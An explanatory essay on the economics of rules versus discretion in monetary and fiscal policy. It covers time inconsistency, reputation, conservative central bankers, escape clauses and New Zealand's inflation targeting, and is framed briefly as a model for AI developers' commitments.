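# Rules versus discretion in monetary and fiscal policy as a model for AI commitments

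## Why would a well-meaning policymaker want to be bound?

"Rules versus discretion" is a long-running debate in economics about how much freedom to give the people who run monetary policy (interest rates and the quantity of money) and fiscal policy (taxes, public spending and borrowing). Policymakers with discretion choose whatever looks best at the time. A rule restricts those choices in advance. The argument that now dominates the debate dates from 1977, and governments have acted on it by making central banks independent, announcing inflation targets and capping budget deficits. More recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and legislators have begun to make similar promises not to train or release AI systems past a stated point unless stated conditions are met.

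In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) claimed that a policymaker who understands the economy perfectly and wants exactly what the public wants can still do better by giving up the freedom to choose afresh each time. Their case for rules therefore doesn't depend on the more obvious concern that policymakers may be incompetent or self-serving.

Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose society would be best off if nobody built houses there, but once houses are built, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees. If people were sure that the government would never protect the houses, they would stay away. But they can see that it will, because by then protecting them will be the right thing to do. So people build, and the government puts up the dams and levees. Nobody has made a mistake, yet society ends up with houses in the wrong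 place and a large bill for protecting them. A law against building on the plain would have avoided both.

Patents raise much the same problem. Once an inventor has spent the money and the invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. A government that decided each case on its merits would therefore never protect anything, and inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott remark that few people take that policy seriously. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of monopoly prices. Kydland and Prescott complain that economists who would find case-by-case decisions absurd for patents were recommending them for inflation and unemployment.

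Both examples show time inconsistency, in which the best plan made today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The government in the flood plain example could have predicted from the start what it would want to do once the houses were built, unlike a government that abandons a plan after an earthquake because it has learned something new.

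Kydland and Prescott state the general result for two periods. The government picks a policy and people make choices in each period, and people's first-period choices depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. When the second period comes, a government with discretion takes the earlier choices as given and picks the best policy from there. It ignores the effect that people's expectations of the second-period policy had on their first-period choices. A government that settled both policies at the start would count that effect. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if people's early choices do not respond to the policy they expect, or if those choices make no difference to how well things turn out. The first condition holds when planning against nature, because a river's height does not depend on expectations about the levee, but it usually fails when planning for people,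 who act on what they expect.

In Kydland and Prescott's account, the problem arises from choices that people have already made when the policymaker decides. They explicitly reject short-sightedness as the explanation, since their policymaker weighs the effect of each decision on the entire future. They also write that the reason for denying policymakers discretion is not "that they are stupid or evil".

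Chari (1988), in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, gives an example in which the government's only aim is the welfare of its citizens, who are all alike. The citizens first decide how much to save. Later they work, and the government must raise a fixed sum by taxing savings and wages. A tax on wages discourages work, while a tax on savings that already exist discourages nothing. If the government can commit in advance, it sets the savings tax just low enough that saving remains worthwhile. For instance, if each unit saved grows to 1.25, a tax of 20 per cent leaves savers with exactly what they saved. People save, and wage taxes cover only the remainder. If the government cannot commit, it will wait until the savings exist and then take all of them, to spare its citizens the more harmful tax on work. The citizens foresee this and save nothing, so the whole sum must come from wages,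 and everyone is worse off than under the commitment.

Chari also separates this problem from an older one, raised by Robert Strotz in the 1950s, in which a person's tastes change over time. In the later literature tastes stay the same, and the inconsistency arises because there is more than one decision maker. The popular example of Odysseus, which appears in Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer for general readers, seems closer to Strotz's case. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens' song. The song changes what he wants, and the sirens sing whether or not he is tied. In the flood plain example, a binding commitment would work by changing what the other side does.

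A commitment helps a policymaker only if it binds, which means it forbids something the policymaker would otherwise do. The Money and Banking primer tests a promise by whether a later policymaker would have both the means and the motive to break it. Its example is a bill passed by the United States House of Representatives to ban government rescues of failing banks. The primer expects such a ban to fail, because in a crisis legislators would have to choose between repealing it and watching the financial system collapse. It prefers to make banks hold enough capital that letting one fail is no longer a disaster, which reduces the motive for a rescue without removing the means.

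### The older case, from ignorance

Economists had argued for rules well before 1977, and the best-known advocate was Milton Friedman. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), he proposed that the government stop adjusting spending programmes and tax rates to the business cycle. In a slump, tax receipts would fall and unemployment payments would rise, and the government would cover the resulting deficit with new money. Surpluses during a boom would take money out of circulation.

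His reason was delay. Time passes between the need for action and anyone's recognising it, then between recognition and action, and then between the action and its effects. An automatic scheme has no first delay and can make the second very short. It cannot do much about the third, and Friedman conceded that if the third delay were long and variable enough, even his own scheme might amplify the swings it was meant to dampen. He thought only that discretionary action would probably do more harm. He was candid about what the case rested on. With much better knowledge of what causes booms and slumps, he wrote, one might not think the proposal the best available; its merit was "minimum reliance on uncertain and untested knowledge". (He had a political motive as well, a preference for the rule of law over the authority of administrators.)

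Twenty years later, in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, Friedman (1968) wrote that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, habitually acted too late and then too much, because it responded to current conditions with measures that would take effect six to fifteen months later. He wanted it to announce a steady growth rate for the quantity of money, about 3 to 5 per cent a year, and keep to it. He cared less about the exact rate than about having a known one.

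Ignorance is a good reason for a rule, but research could remove it. Kydland and Prescott said at the start of their paper that their case for rules, unlike Friedman's, does not depend on ignorance. For the time being, they recommended much the same policies as he did, constant money growth and constant tax rates, reasoning that nobody yet had a tested theory of economic fluctuations. But they added that policymakers should follow rules even after such a theory arrives.

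Kydland and Prescott also simulated capable economists working with an incomplete picture. In the simulation, a government uses a tax credit to steady business investment. Its economists estimate how firms invest and compute the best credit. Firms adapt to the new policy, the economists find that their estimates no longer fit, and the cycle begins again. In one run, performance improved in the first two rounds but deteriorated after the third, and the process settled at a policy clearly worse than leaving the credit alone, by a margin equivalent to the economy being about 10 per cent off its targets. In another run, the process never settled and the swings kept growing. Kydland and Prescott chose parameters they considered reasonable for these examples, so they show that this can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

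White's textbook, *The Theory of Monetary Institutions*, gives three separate reasons for rules: ignorance and delay, the political temptations of those in office, and time inconsistency. These call for different remedies. Better forecasting helps with ignorance, and more honest or better-insulated officials help with political temptation, but neither helps with time inconsistency, the problem facing the government in the flood plain example. White also cites the economist Bennett McCallum's warning that a rule need not be a fixed number. A rule can specify in advance how the central bank will respond to a slump, so policy can be active without being discretionary.

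### Inflation when everyone can see it coming

The 1977 argument has had most influence on monetary policy. The version for inflation assumes that unemployment falls below its normal level, which economists call the natural rate, only when inflation is higher than people expected. Friedman had explained the mechanism in his 1968 paper. Employers and workers agree on wages with some rate of price increase in mind. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper for employers than either side intended, and they hire more. Workers soon notice the higher cost of living and ask for higher wages, and the extra jobs disappear. Friedman's personal judgement was that the initial effect lasts two to five years. The mechanism also works in reverse. When Brazil brought inflation down from more than 75 per cent a year to about 45 per cent, unemployment at first rose sharply, because wages were still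 rising at a pace suited to the old rate.

Kydland and Prescott built this premise into their model and added that the public forecasts policy intelligently. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, then gave the problem a form simple enough to work by hand. In each period the policymaker wants to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

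Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation, and *a* and *b* are their weights.

Barro and Gordon give two reasons why a benevolent policymaker would value surprise inflation. First, taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so the natural rate of unemployment may be too high by the public's own standards. Unexpected inflation undoes some of that distortion. Second, it shrinks the real value of government debt. With American public debt at around $1 trillion in 1981, one extra point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, roughly what the Federal Reserve earned in a year from creating money. Barro and Gordon are less sure about the harm inflation does, and admit that economists have never explained very convincingly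 why it is as harmful as people think.

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 4. A policymaker with discretion takes expectations as given, since people have already signed their contracts. Each further point of inflation brings a benefit of 4 and does harm equal to the rate inflation has already reached. The policymaker therefore does best to raise inflation to 4, whatever people expected. But the public can work this out too, so people expect inflation of 4 and are not surprised when it happens.

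| What people expect | What the policymaker does | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | keeps inflation at 0 (the rule) | 0 |
| 4 | chooses 4 (discretion) | 8 |
| 0 | chooses 4 (a surprise) | −8 |
| 4 | chooses 0 (restraint that nobody believed in) | 16 |

Discretion produces four points of inflation and a loss of 8, but unemployment is the same as it would be with stable prices. This extra inflation with no gain in employment is called the inflation bias. A rule that fixes inflation at zero removes the bias and reduces the loss to 0.

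The third row shows why the rule is hard to keep. Once people trust it and expect zero inflation, the policymaker can deliver 4 and reach a loss of −8. That is 8 better than keeping the rule, a gain Barro and Gordon call the temptation. Even a policymaker who cares only about the public faces it, because the public shares in the benefit of being surprised. But the policymaker cannot regularly get this result from people who understand the situation, and trying to do so leads back to the second row.

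The fourth row, which follows from the same formula, shows why a policymaker who regrets the inflation does not simply stop it. While people still expect inflation of 4, delivering zero inflation doubles the loss from 8 to 16, which is a simplified version of what happened in Brazil.

The model's conclusion follows from its premise about surprises. Whether the model explains the inflation that countries have actually had is a separate question, which depends on the evidence on central banks.

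### What a good name can support

A rule needs something to enforce it, such as a law or an outside body with power over the policymaker. Barro and Gordon asked how far reputation alone could enforce a rule. Reputation here means the public's belief, based on past conduct, that the policymaker will do what it announced.

In their set-up, people believe the announcement if inflation in the last period matched what they had expected. If it did not, they expect the discretionary rate of 4 for one period and then believe announcements again. A policymaker who has promised zero inflation can therefore gain 8 today by cheating, but will then have a loss of 8 instead of 0 in the next period. If the policymaker gives the next period a weight of δ relative to this one, that penalty is worth 8δ today. Because δ is less than 1, the penalty is always smaller than the gain, so the public has no reason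 to believe a promise of zero.

A less ambitious promise can survive. If the policymaker promises some positive rate, a surprise has less to add, and the temptation shrinks faster than the penalty does. The lowest rate that reputation can sustain is the one at which the two are equal:

lowest sustainable inflation = (b/a) × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

With a = 1 and b = 4, the lowest inflation a policymaker can credibly promise is about 0.21 if they give the next period a weight of 0.9, and 1.33 if they give it a weight of 0.5. As the weight approaches zero, the lowest credible promise rises toward 4, the inflation rate under discretion, and reputation does less and less to lower inflation.

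The exact figures depend heavily on the assumption that distrust lasts for one period, and Barro and Gordon acknowledge that they have no satisfactory way to say how long it should last. If a single breach destroyed trust for ever, a policymaker facing the numbers above could sustain zero inflation at any δ of one half or more. Within the model the harshest punishment is always the best, because nobody ever has to carry it out. In practice inflation depends partly on events outside the policymaker's control, so the public would sometimes punish an honest central bank. Barro and Gordon think that some limited period of distrust would then be better. Chari objects that reputation of this kind works only if people's beliefs change abruptly after a small breach, and that as long as nobody commits the breach, history contains no evidence of how they would react.

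Some economists go further and hold that a policymaker free of outside constraint cannot keep to a rule at all, because everyone knows the policymaker would gain by breaking it. McCallum (2004) disagrees in *The 2004 Nobel Prize in Economics*, written when Kydland and Prescott received the award. He argues that if the policymaker consistently behaves as the rule requires, people will notice and adjust their expectations, though not at once. With the numbers above, the early losses are at least bearable, since the loss in a period of disbelief is 16, compared with 8 under discretion, and each later period of trust avoids a loss of 8. His argument shows how a policymaker might earn a reputation, but it does less to explain why someone who has earned one would keep turning down the gain of 8 from a surprise. The policymaker must still put a high weight on the future to do that.

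A policymaker can come to put less weight on the future. Barro and Gordon expect this in wartime, when immediate needs are more pressing than later ones. A chance that the arrangement will soon end has the same effect, because a penalty that may never arrive counts for less. The extreme case is an end date that everybody knows. In the last period the policymaker has no later distrust to fear, so he cheats, and people expect him to. That removes the penalty for cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In the basic model, then, no promise of a better outcome than discretion is believable at any date.

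Reputation supports a promise less well when the future counts for less. This is a problem because a crisis that makes the future count for less is also likely to make a surprise more valuable. Kydland and Prescott instead suggested simple rules, so that anyone could see a departure from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, when they would no longer surprise anybody.

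## How can a promise leave room for surprises?

Kydland and Prescott's exception for emergencies needs careful design too. In the Barro and Gordon model nothing unforeseen happens, so a promise of zero inflation every year has no drawback. Real economies suffer shocks, such as a sudden rise in the price of oil, after people have signed their wage contracts. A policymaker with discretion can soften a slump with surprise inflation, but one who must keep inflation at zero can't.

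Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, use a loss that includes shocks:

loss = (π − πᵉ − K + u)² + aπ²

As before, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation. K is the amount by which output normally falls short of what society would like, u is the shock to output (negative in a slump), and *a* is the weight on inflation. In their numerical example K is 1 and *a* is 2. Discretion then produces an inflation bias of half a point. In a year without a shock, the loss is 1 under a rule of zero inflation and 1.5 under discretion. In a slump of 3 per cent, it is 16 under the rule and 13.5 under discretion. Over many years the ranking depends on the variance of the shocks, which is the average squared shock:

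| Policy | Average loss, variance 1 | Average loss, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation every year | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Discretion | 2.17 | 3.50 |
| Best rule that responds to shocks | 1.67 | 3.00 |

Under the best rule, inflation averages zero but rises by one percentage point for every 3 per cent that a shock cuts from output, and falls at the same rate in a boom.

In his 1986 paper *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff explains why a legislature can't simply write such a rule into law. Nobody drafting it could foresee every kind of shock. In 1960, for instance, economists knew much less about how to respond to an oil shock than they did by the 1980s. A vaguely worded exception would cover more cases, but governments would abuse it. A long list of precise exceptions would make it hard for the public to check whether the government was complying.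 Economists have therefore looked for arrangements that come close to the best rule without spelling it out.

### Choosing the banker, or paying him differently

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggests that society appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. People know that this banker will be slow to inflate, so they expect less inflation, which lowers actual inflation. Legislators will still be tempted by surprise inflation and may complain that interest rates are too high, but Rogoff argues that they will reappoint the banker because having him in charge keeps expected inflation low for the next period.

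But a banker who dislikes inflation this much does too little about a slump, so employment varies more. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. In the example above, with a shock variance of 1, the best weight is about 5.4, compared with society's 2. The average loss is then 1.83, which is lower than under discretion or zero inflation but higher than under the best rule. The best weight falls as shocks get larger. With a variance of 3, it is about 3.5, and the average loss is 3.27.

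The arrangement assumes that the legislature can hand over control of the money supply and leave it alone for a while. Some economists doubt this because they see the central bank as a "mere veil" that the government would overrule in any real conflict. Rogoff takes the objection seriously but thinks legislatures are slow, since committee hearings and debates take time. If surprise inflation has only short-lived effects, even a short commitment is useful. The public must also be able to judge what a candidate really thinks about inflation, though the candidate's career and past statements give some evidence.

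Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that a contract tying the banker's reward to actual inflation can do better. In the example, a penalty of 2 units of loss for each point of inflation would be enough. The temptation to push output above its normal level is equally strong every year, so a constant penalty per point cancels it and leaves the banker free to respond to shocks as society would wish. The average loss falls to 1.67, the same as under the best rule. Walsh found that the contract works even if the central bank knows things that the government doesn't.

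An inflation target can achieve the same result as a contract. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, proposed giving the central bank a target equal to the inflation rate society wants minus the inflation bias. In the example, the bank would aim for −0.5 per cent and overshoot by half a point on average, so inflation would average zero. He thought a target would be easier to implement than a contract, and better than Rogoff's banker because it doesn't distort the response to shocks.

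Both results depend on the bias being the same every year. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, suppose that wage-setters hear some news about the coming shock before they sign wage contracts, so the bias varies with the news. If the central banker's contract or inflation target can't remove the varying part, the government still benefits from appointing a banker with a stronger dislike of inflation, even when it can also use the other devices.

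Walsh's contract also needs someone to collect the charge, and the government has the same temptation as the banker. Once a surprise has raised employment, the government has what it wanted and little reason to punish anyone for it. Haubrich and Ritter point out that an incentive contract is itself a commitment, so it also needs something to make it hold. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995), Walsh thought that New Zealand's system came closest to a performance contract, though it had not yet really been tested.

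### What should an exception cost?

Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) keeps Rogoff's banker but lets the government dismiss him at some loss to itself. When a shock is small, dismissal isn't worth the loss, so the banker can follow his own preferences. When a shock is extreme, he knows the government would rather accept the loss than his usual policy, so he gives way. The appointment keeps average inflation low, and the threat of dismissal makes the banker respond to extreme shocks. Because people expect him to give way sometimes, average inflation is a little higher than if nobody could dismiss him. The scheme also assumes that the government can't avoid the loss if it dismisses him.

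That cost has to be high enough to protect the banker in ordinary times. *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995) extended the work of Rogoff and Lohmann and found that a central bank should have more independence where the natural rate of unemployment is higher and where surprise inflation brings greater benefits, both of which strengthen the temptation to inflate.

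Suppose that breaking a limit gains the policymaker 1 in ordinary times and 10 in an emergency. If each override carries a penalty of 3, the policymaker breaks the limit only in an emergency, as intended. If the ordinary gain rises to 5 and the penalty stays at 3, the policymaker breaks the limit all the time. A penalty between 5 and 10 would again restrict overrides to emergencies. If the ordinary gain reached 10, no fixed penalty could prevent overrides in ordinary times and still allow them in emergencies. Whoever writes an exception therefore has to set the penalty according to the temptation policymakers will face when they use it, which may be much greater than the temptation when the exception is drafted.

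The temptation can grow when people expect the exception to be used. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied governments that fix their exchange rate but can devalue the currency at a political cost. Devaluation has the same effect as surprise inflation in the earlier models. Workers who expect a devaluation ask for higher wages to protect themselves. If the government then holds the rate, those wages cause unemployment, so it has more to gain by devaluing. In the example, the ordinary gain might be 1 while people trust the limit and 5 once they stop. With an override cost of 3, the limit is kept if people trust it and overridden if they don't, so either belief turns out to be correct.

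Obstfeld worked through several cases with assumed numbers. In one, the penalty for devaluing is set so that the government devalues in about 13.5 per cent of periods, the best frequency for society. The loss is 1.90, on a scale where the best rule that responds to shocks scores 0. But under the same penalty, people may instead expect frequent devaluations, and the government then devalues about 45 per cent of the time. The loss is then 2.65, worse than the 2.16 from fixing the exchange rate permanently. In another case, with a policymaker less inclined to respond to unemployment, the worst outcome is almost as bad as having no commitment.

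These examples show that an escape clause can backfire, but not how often it does. Obstfeld thought the pattern probably fitted Italy at the end of the 1980s, where people could suffer the effects of an expected devaluation even when none took place. In 1989 Italian treasury bills paid 12.7 per cent, when comparable German rates were 7.1 per cent, and Italian unemployment was 12 per cent. He acknowledged that Italy's large public debt may have been part of the reason.

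Obstfeld also insisted that the cost must fall on the policymaker personally, for example as lost political support or a pay cut that goes back into the budget. A cost that fell on society as a whole would not give the policymaker a reason to limit the exception to cases where society would want it used. Setting the cost accurately requires more knowledge of the economy than anyone has. A prohibitive cost avoids the bad outcome, but it also rules out devaluation in an emergency.

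Policymakers who set the penalty for overriding their own promises have a reason to keep it low, because they may have to bear it. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) see the penalty for going back on a promise as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments on exchange rates.

### The gold standard in wartime

An exception may need no penalty for its use if everyone can see whether its condition has been met. Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price, and they suspended the promise during major wars. *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1995) interprets this as a rule with built-in exceptions for wars and financial panics, according to Haubrich and Ritter. The public can easily tell whether there is a war, and a government would find it hard to invent one as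 an excuse to print money.

Such a short list leaves out emergencies nobody thought of, and a government may regret its promise when one occurs. Bordo and Kydland accept this risk because a rule that covered everything would leave the public unsure whether the government still meant to follow the original plan. The arrangement also assumes that people expect the government to go back to gold after the war. Rogoff notes that even with just a wartime exception, the law would have to define a war and specify how to set the money supply afterwards.

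Haubrich and Ritter argue that if the rule placed no limits on governments in wartime, it is more natural to say that governments abandoned it and later adopted it again. They see the Resumption Act of 1875, in which Congress committed the United States to return to gold by 1879, as a new commitment after the discretion of the Civil War. On this reading, a lender during the war had to guess whether a later government would make a new promise, whereas Bordo and Kydland treat the return to gold as part of the original promise, so the lender could reasonably expect it.

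In Haubrich and Ritter's model, a policymaker can adopt or leave a rule at any time, but either change causes a loss. The policymaker does better with the rule when shocks are small and with discretion when they are large. For shocks in between, the policymaker keeps whatever arrangement is already in place, because switching would lose more than it gained. Two governments facing the same conditions may therefore have different policies if their histories differ.

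The model may also help explain why governments put off making promises. Suppose that adopting the rule adds no loss of its own but is permanent. With the values used in the table and a variance of 1, the rule has the lower average loss, yet the government adopts it only if the current shock is smaller than about 1.02 in either direction. When the shock is larger, which happens about 30 per cent of the time, waiting is better because the government can still commit next year. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive.

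### When only the policymaker sees the shock

The public can't check an exception if only the policymaker knows whether there is an emergency. Economists have studied this mostly for public spending, and their models start from present bias, the tendency to give today extra weight over every later date. Suppose someone multiplies the value of anything in the future by 0.7, however far off it is. They prefer 110 in two years to 100 next year, since both amounts shrink in the same proportion. A year later, they can have 100 now or wait another year for 110. They now value the 110 at only 77, so they take the 100.

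This kind of time inconsistency doesn't depend on the public's expectations. It is closer to Strotz's problem of changing tastes than to the flood plain example. A government might behave this way because it gets the credit for spending now and a later government will have to deal with the debt.

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) ask how far to restrict a decision-maker who has present bias but knows something useful about current needs. They find conditions under which the best rule is a cap with complete freedom below it.

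A made-up example shows why a cap can work. Suppose the spending a country needs each year is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Only the government knows the figure, and it always wants to spend 2 more than that. The harm is the square of the gap between spending and need. With no limit, the harm is 4 every year. Asking the government what it needs doesn't help, because it will overstate the figure. Fixing spending at 5 is worse than having no limit, with an average harm of about 8.3. The best cap is 8, which reduces the average harm to about 2.9. The government still overspends by 2 when the need is below 6, but when the need is above 6 it spends exactly 8, which is the average need in those years.

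A cap needs a penalty to enforce it. Clayton and Schaab (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, note that bounds on inflation amount to a schedule of penalties, with none inside the bounds and sufficiently large ones outside. In the spending example, a government that needs 10 wants to spend 12. Keeping to the cap of 8 would mean a loss of 16 by its own measure, so only a penalty above 16 is sure to stop it from exceeding the cap.

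Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, study what happens when there is a limit to how large penalties can be. Suppose the heaviest possible penalty in the example is 9. The government will then break a cap of 8 whenever the need is above 9. Society can accept breaches in the worst tenth of years, or raise the cap to 9, where the penalty is just large enough to prevent them. Either choice gives an average harm of 3.1 before counting the penalties. If punishing the government also hurts the public, raising the cap is better here. If extreme needs were much rarer, keeping the lower cap and accepting an occasional breach could be better, because a higher cap allows more overspending in every year when the limit binds.

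### Letting the target move

Sometimes a rule stops making sense because people learn that the theory behind it was wrong. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, point out that the best plan at the start depends on policymakers' model of the economy at the time, which they will eventually revise. If they then work out a new best plan, they may seem to be breaking their promise. If they keep to the old one, they follow a plan they know is worse. Brendon and Ellison suggest looking for policies that remain reasonably good when judged from any date. Under these policies, old promises still count, but for less and less as time passes. Their approach still assumes that the policymaker has some way of committing.

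In the 2023 version of their paper, Clayton and Schaab let the central bank move its own inflation target. The bank sees lasting changes in the economy that the government and private firms can't see directly. It can adjust the target in response, but only one period ahead. Its penalty in each period is

penalty = b × (inflation − target)

where the bank inherits both the target and *b*, the charge per point, from the period before. If the target is 2 per cent and *b* is 3, inflation of 4 per cent costs the bank 6. Raising the target now would help only next period. The delay prevents the obvious abuse, which is to create surprise inflation and then move the target to excuse it. In their basic model the temptation concerns only the current period, and the bank and the government agree about everything from the next period onwards.

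The bank might still lie about what it has seen. Firms set prices partly according to the inflation they expect, so the bank would like them to expect less inflation than it does. Suppose it foresees a need for 3 per cent inflation next year but reports that 2 per cent will do. Output benefits today, but next year's target is set at 2 per cent, and the bank is penalised for the extra point. If instead it exaggerates to get an easier target, firms expect more inflation and today's trade-off between inflation and output gets worse. With the right penalty, the two incentives exactly offset each other.

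The further ahead firms care about inflation, the further in advance the bank must set its target. In one standard model of price-setting, Clayton and Schaab find that nearly all the promises that matter fall within five years, the interval at which the Bank of Canada reviews its target. The result also requires that the government and firms have the same information, and that penalties hurt the central bank without hurting the government. Clayton and Schaab write that it isn't clear how their results would carry over if punishing the bank also hurts the government and rewards can't make up for penalties.

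## Does an independent central bank keep inflation low?

New Zealand came closer than any other country to writing the economists' contracts into law. Consumer prices there rose by 480 per cent between 1974 and 1988, according to *Part IV. New Zealand* (1997), a chapter in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Economic Policy Review*. By March 1988 inflation was falling into single figures, and the finance minister, Roger Douglas, worried that people would expect the central bank to settle for 5 to 7 per cent. He told a television interviewer that he was thinking of "around 0, or 0 to 1%". Don Brash, who became governor of the central bank later that year, tells the story in *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation*.

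The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act of 1989 gave the bank a single objective, stable prices, and let it choose how to pursue that objective. The finance minister and the governor had to negotiate an inflation target and publish it in a Policy Targets Agreement. The first agreement, in March 1990, required the bank to bring inflation down to between 0 and 2 per cent by December 1992. If the bank missed the target, the minister could dismiss the governor. *Legislating for independence*, an entry in Te Ara, the national encyclopedia, explains that the government could also override the agreement in extreme circumstances. New Zealand's bank was thus an agent of the government with a published task, whereas Germany's Bundesbank, long the model of an independent central bank, decided for itself how fast to reduce inflation and then justified its choice to the public.

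New Zealand's agreements had exceptions for events such as a jump in import prices, a rise in sales tax or an outbreak of livestock disease. The bank could accept the direct effect on prices but had to stop it from spreading into general inflation. To apply these exceptions, the bank calculated "underlying inflation", which excluded the shocks it judged significant, including oil prices twice and timber prices once. These exceptions were harder for the public to verify than war, the main exception under the gold standard. The public had to rely on a figure calculated by the same bank whose performance it measured, although the national statistics office published the ordinary inflation rate alongside it.

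Politicians changed the first agreement within a year. Both main parties had supported the target before the election of October 1990, but the new National Party government thought that bringing inflation down so quickly sacrificed too much output and too many jobs, so it gave the bank an extra year to reach the target. The bank didn't need the extra year, because underlying inflation was already 1.7 per cent by December 1991.

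### Above 2 per cent

The ceiling first became hard to keep to in 1994, when the economy was growing by about 6 per cent a year. The bank tightened policy, and short-term interest rates rose from 5.5 to 9.5 per cent between June and December. Underlying inflation still reached 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 1995. The ordinary rate reached 4.6 per cent, largely because the price index included the higher mortgage payments that the bank's tightening had caused. Brash took "full responsibility" for acting too late but called the breach temporary and refused to resign. The finance minister, William Birch, backed him. In 1996 inflation went above the ceiling again, and the bank's board advised the minister to keep Brash.

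By then, voters were complaining more about interest rates than about inflation, and exporters were suffering from a strong currency. After the election of October 1996, the National Party needed the support of New Zealand First, a populist party that wanted monetary policy to pursue growth and employment too. In December, their coalition made its first substantive announcement, a new inflation target of 0 to 3 per cent. Brash described the change as modest, since the bank would now aim for 1.5 per cent instead of 1. He also saw an advantage in a wider band, because hitting a very narrow one required large swings in interest rates.

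In 1995 Walsh had written that nobody had really tested New Zealand's system, and these two breaches tested only part of it. Walsh's contract is meant to deter a central banker from creating surprise inflation to raise employment. But Brash was keeping interest rates above 9 per cent, and nobody thought his policy was too loose. So we learn little from his staying in office about whether a minister would dismiss a governor whose inflation had helped the government. We learn more from the change of target. A government that wanted a looser limit could negotiate a new agreement, but it had to do so in public, and the midpoint moved by only half a percentage point.

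By 2017 the target was 1 to 3 per cent "on average over the medium term", with a focus on 2 per cent, as MSCNewsWire's *Renewed policy targets agreement signed* reports. In 2018 Parliament gave the bank a second objective of supporting employment and transferred interest-rate decisions from the governor to a committee. A later government removed the employment objective in 2023.

Many countries copied the basic arrangement, called inflation targeting, in which the central bank has a public numerical goal for inflation and chooses how to reach it. Bernanke and Mishkin (1997), in *Inflation Targeting*, called this "constrained discretion" and distinguished it from an ironclad rule of the kind Friedman wanted. His rule would have fixed the bank's actions by setting the growth rate of the money supply, whereas an inflation target fixes the result the bank should achieve. Short-term interest rates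 in New Zealand fell from 14.6 per cent in August 1990 to below 5 per cent in December 1993 and rose to 9.5 per cent a year later, without the bank breaking any promise about interest rates. Mishkin's *Improving the use of discretion in monetary policy* later described the arrangement as a discretionary regime with "rule-like attributes".

How much an inflation target constrains a central bank depends largely on how soon the bank has to meet it. If inflation must be within the target range every quarter, the bank has little room to respond to a slump. A deadline of "over the medium term" gives the bank much more room, but makes it harder for the public to tell whether the bank is failing.

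### What the cross-country evidence shows

New Zealand's inflation had fallen from almost 17 per cent in early 1985 to about 5 per cent before anyone signed a targets agreement, so its history alone can't show how much the Act achieved. Economists have tried to find out whether independence keeps inflation low by comparing many countries, which requires a way to measure each central bank's independence.

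Researchers usually measure independence by scoring each country's central bank law. Typical questions are how long the governor serves, whether the government can overrule the bank, whether price stability is its main objective, and whether it may lend to the government. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) extended the largest current index to cover 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. The index has 42 criteria in six equally weighted groups, and its scores run from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). Other researchers choose different questions or weights, and *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, a survey of the field by Eijffinger and de Haan, found that indices rate some banks strikingly differently.

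A high score for legal independence doesn't guarantee independence in practice. The law may give governors a six-year term, but the government may regularly force them out after two. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti therefore also counted how often governors changed in their 1992 study of 72 countries. In advanced economies, more legal independence went with lower and steadier inflation. In developing countries it did not, but those that replaced their governors more often had higher inflation. In *Central bank independence*, a speech reviewing this research, Bundesbank president Nagel (2026) notes that governments may dismiss governors because inflation is already high, which would make turnover a result of inflation rather than a cause.

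Alesina and Summers (1993) compared sixteen mostly rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and less variable inflation, without slower or less steady economic growth. The finding on average growth fits the Barro and Gordon model, in which discretion adds inflation without adding jobs. The steadiness of growth is more surprising, because Rogoff expected his banker to make employment more variable. Either the banks were more flexible than Rogoff's banker, or countries with independent banks were better run in other ways that offset the extra variability.

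Simple comparisons like these leave out many other differences between countries. *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?* (Campillo and Miron, 1996) considered several possible causes together and found that central bank independence was relatively unimportant. A country's openness to trade and its need for tax revenue mattered more. This makes sense, because both affect the temptation to inflate. Surprise inflation tends to weaken the currency and make imports more expensive, so an open economy has less to gain from it. A government that struggles to collect ordinary taxes has more to gain, because it can raise revenue by creating money.

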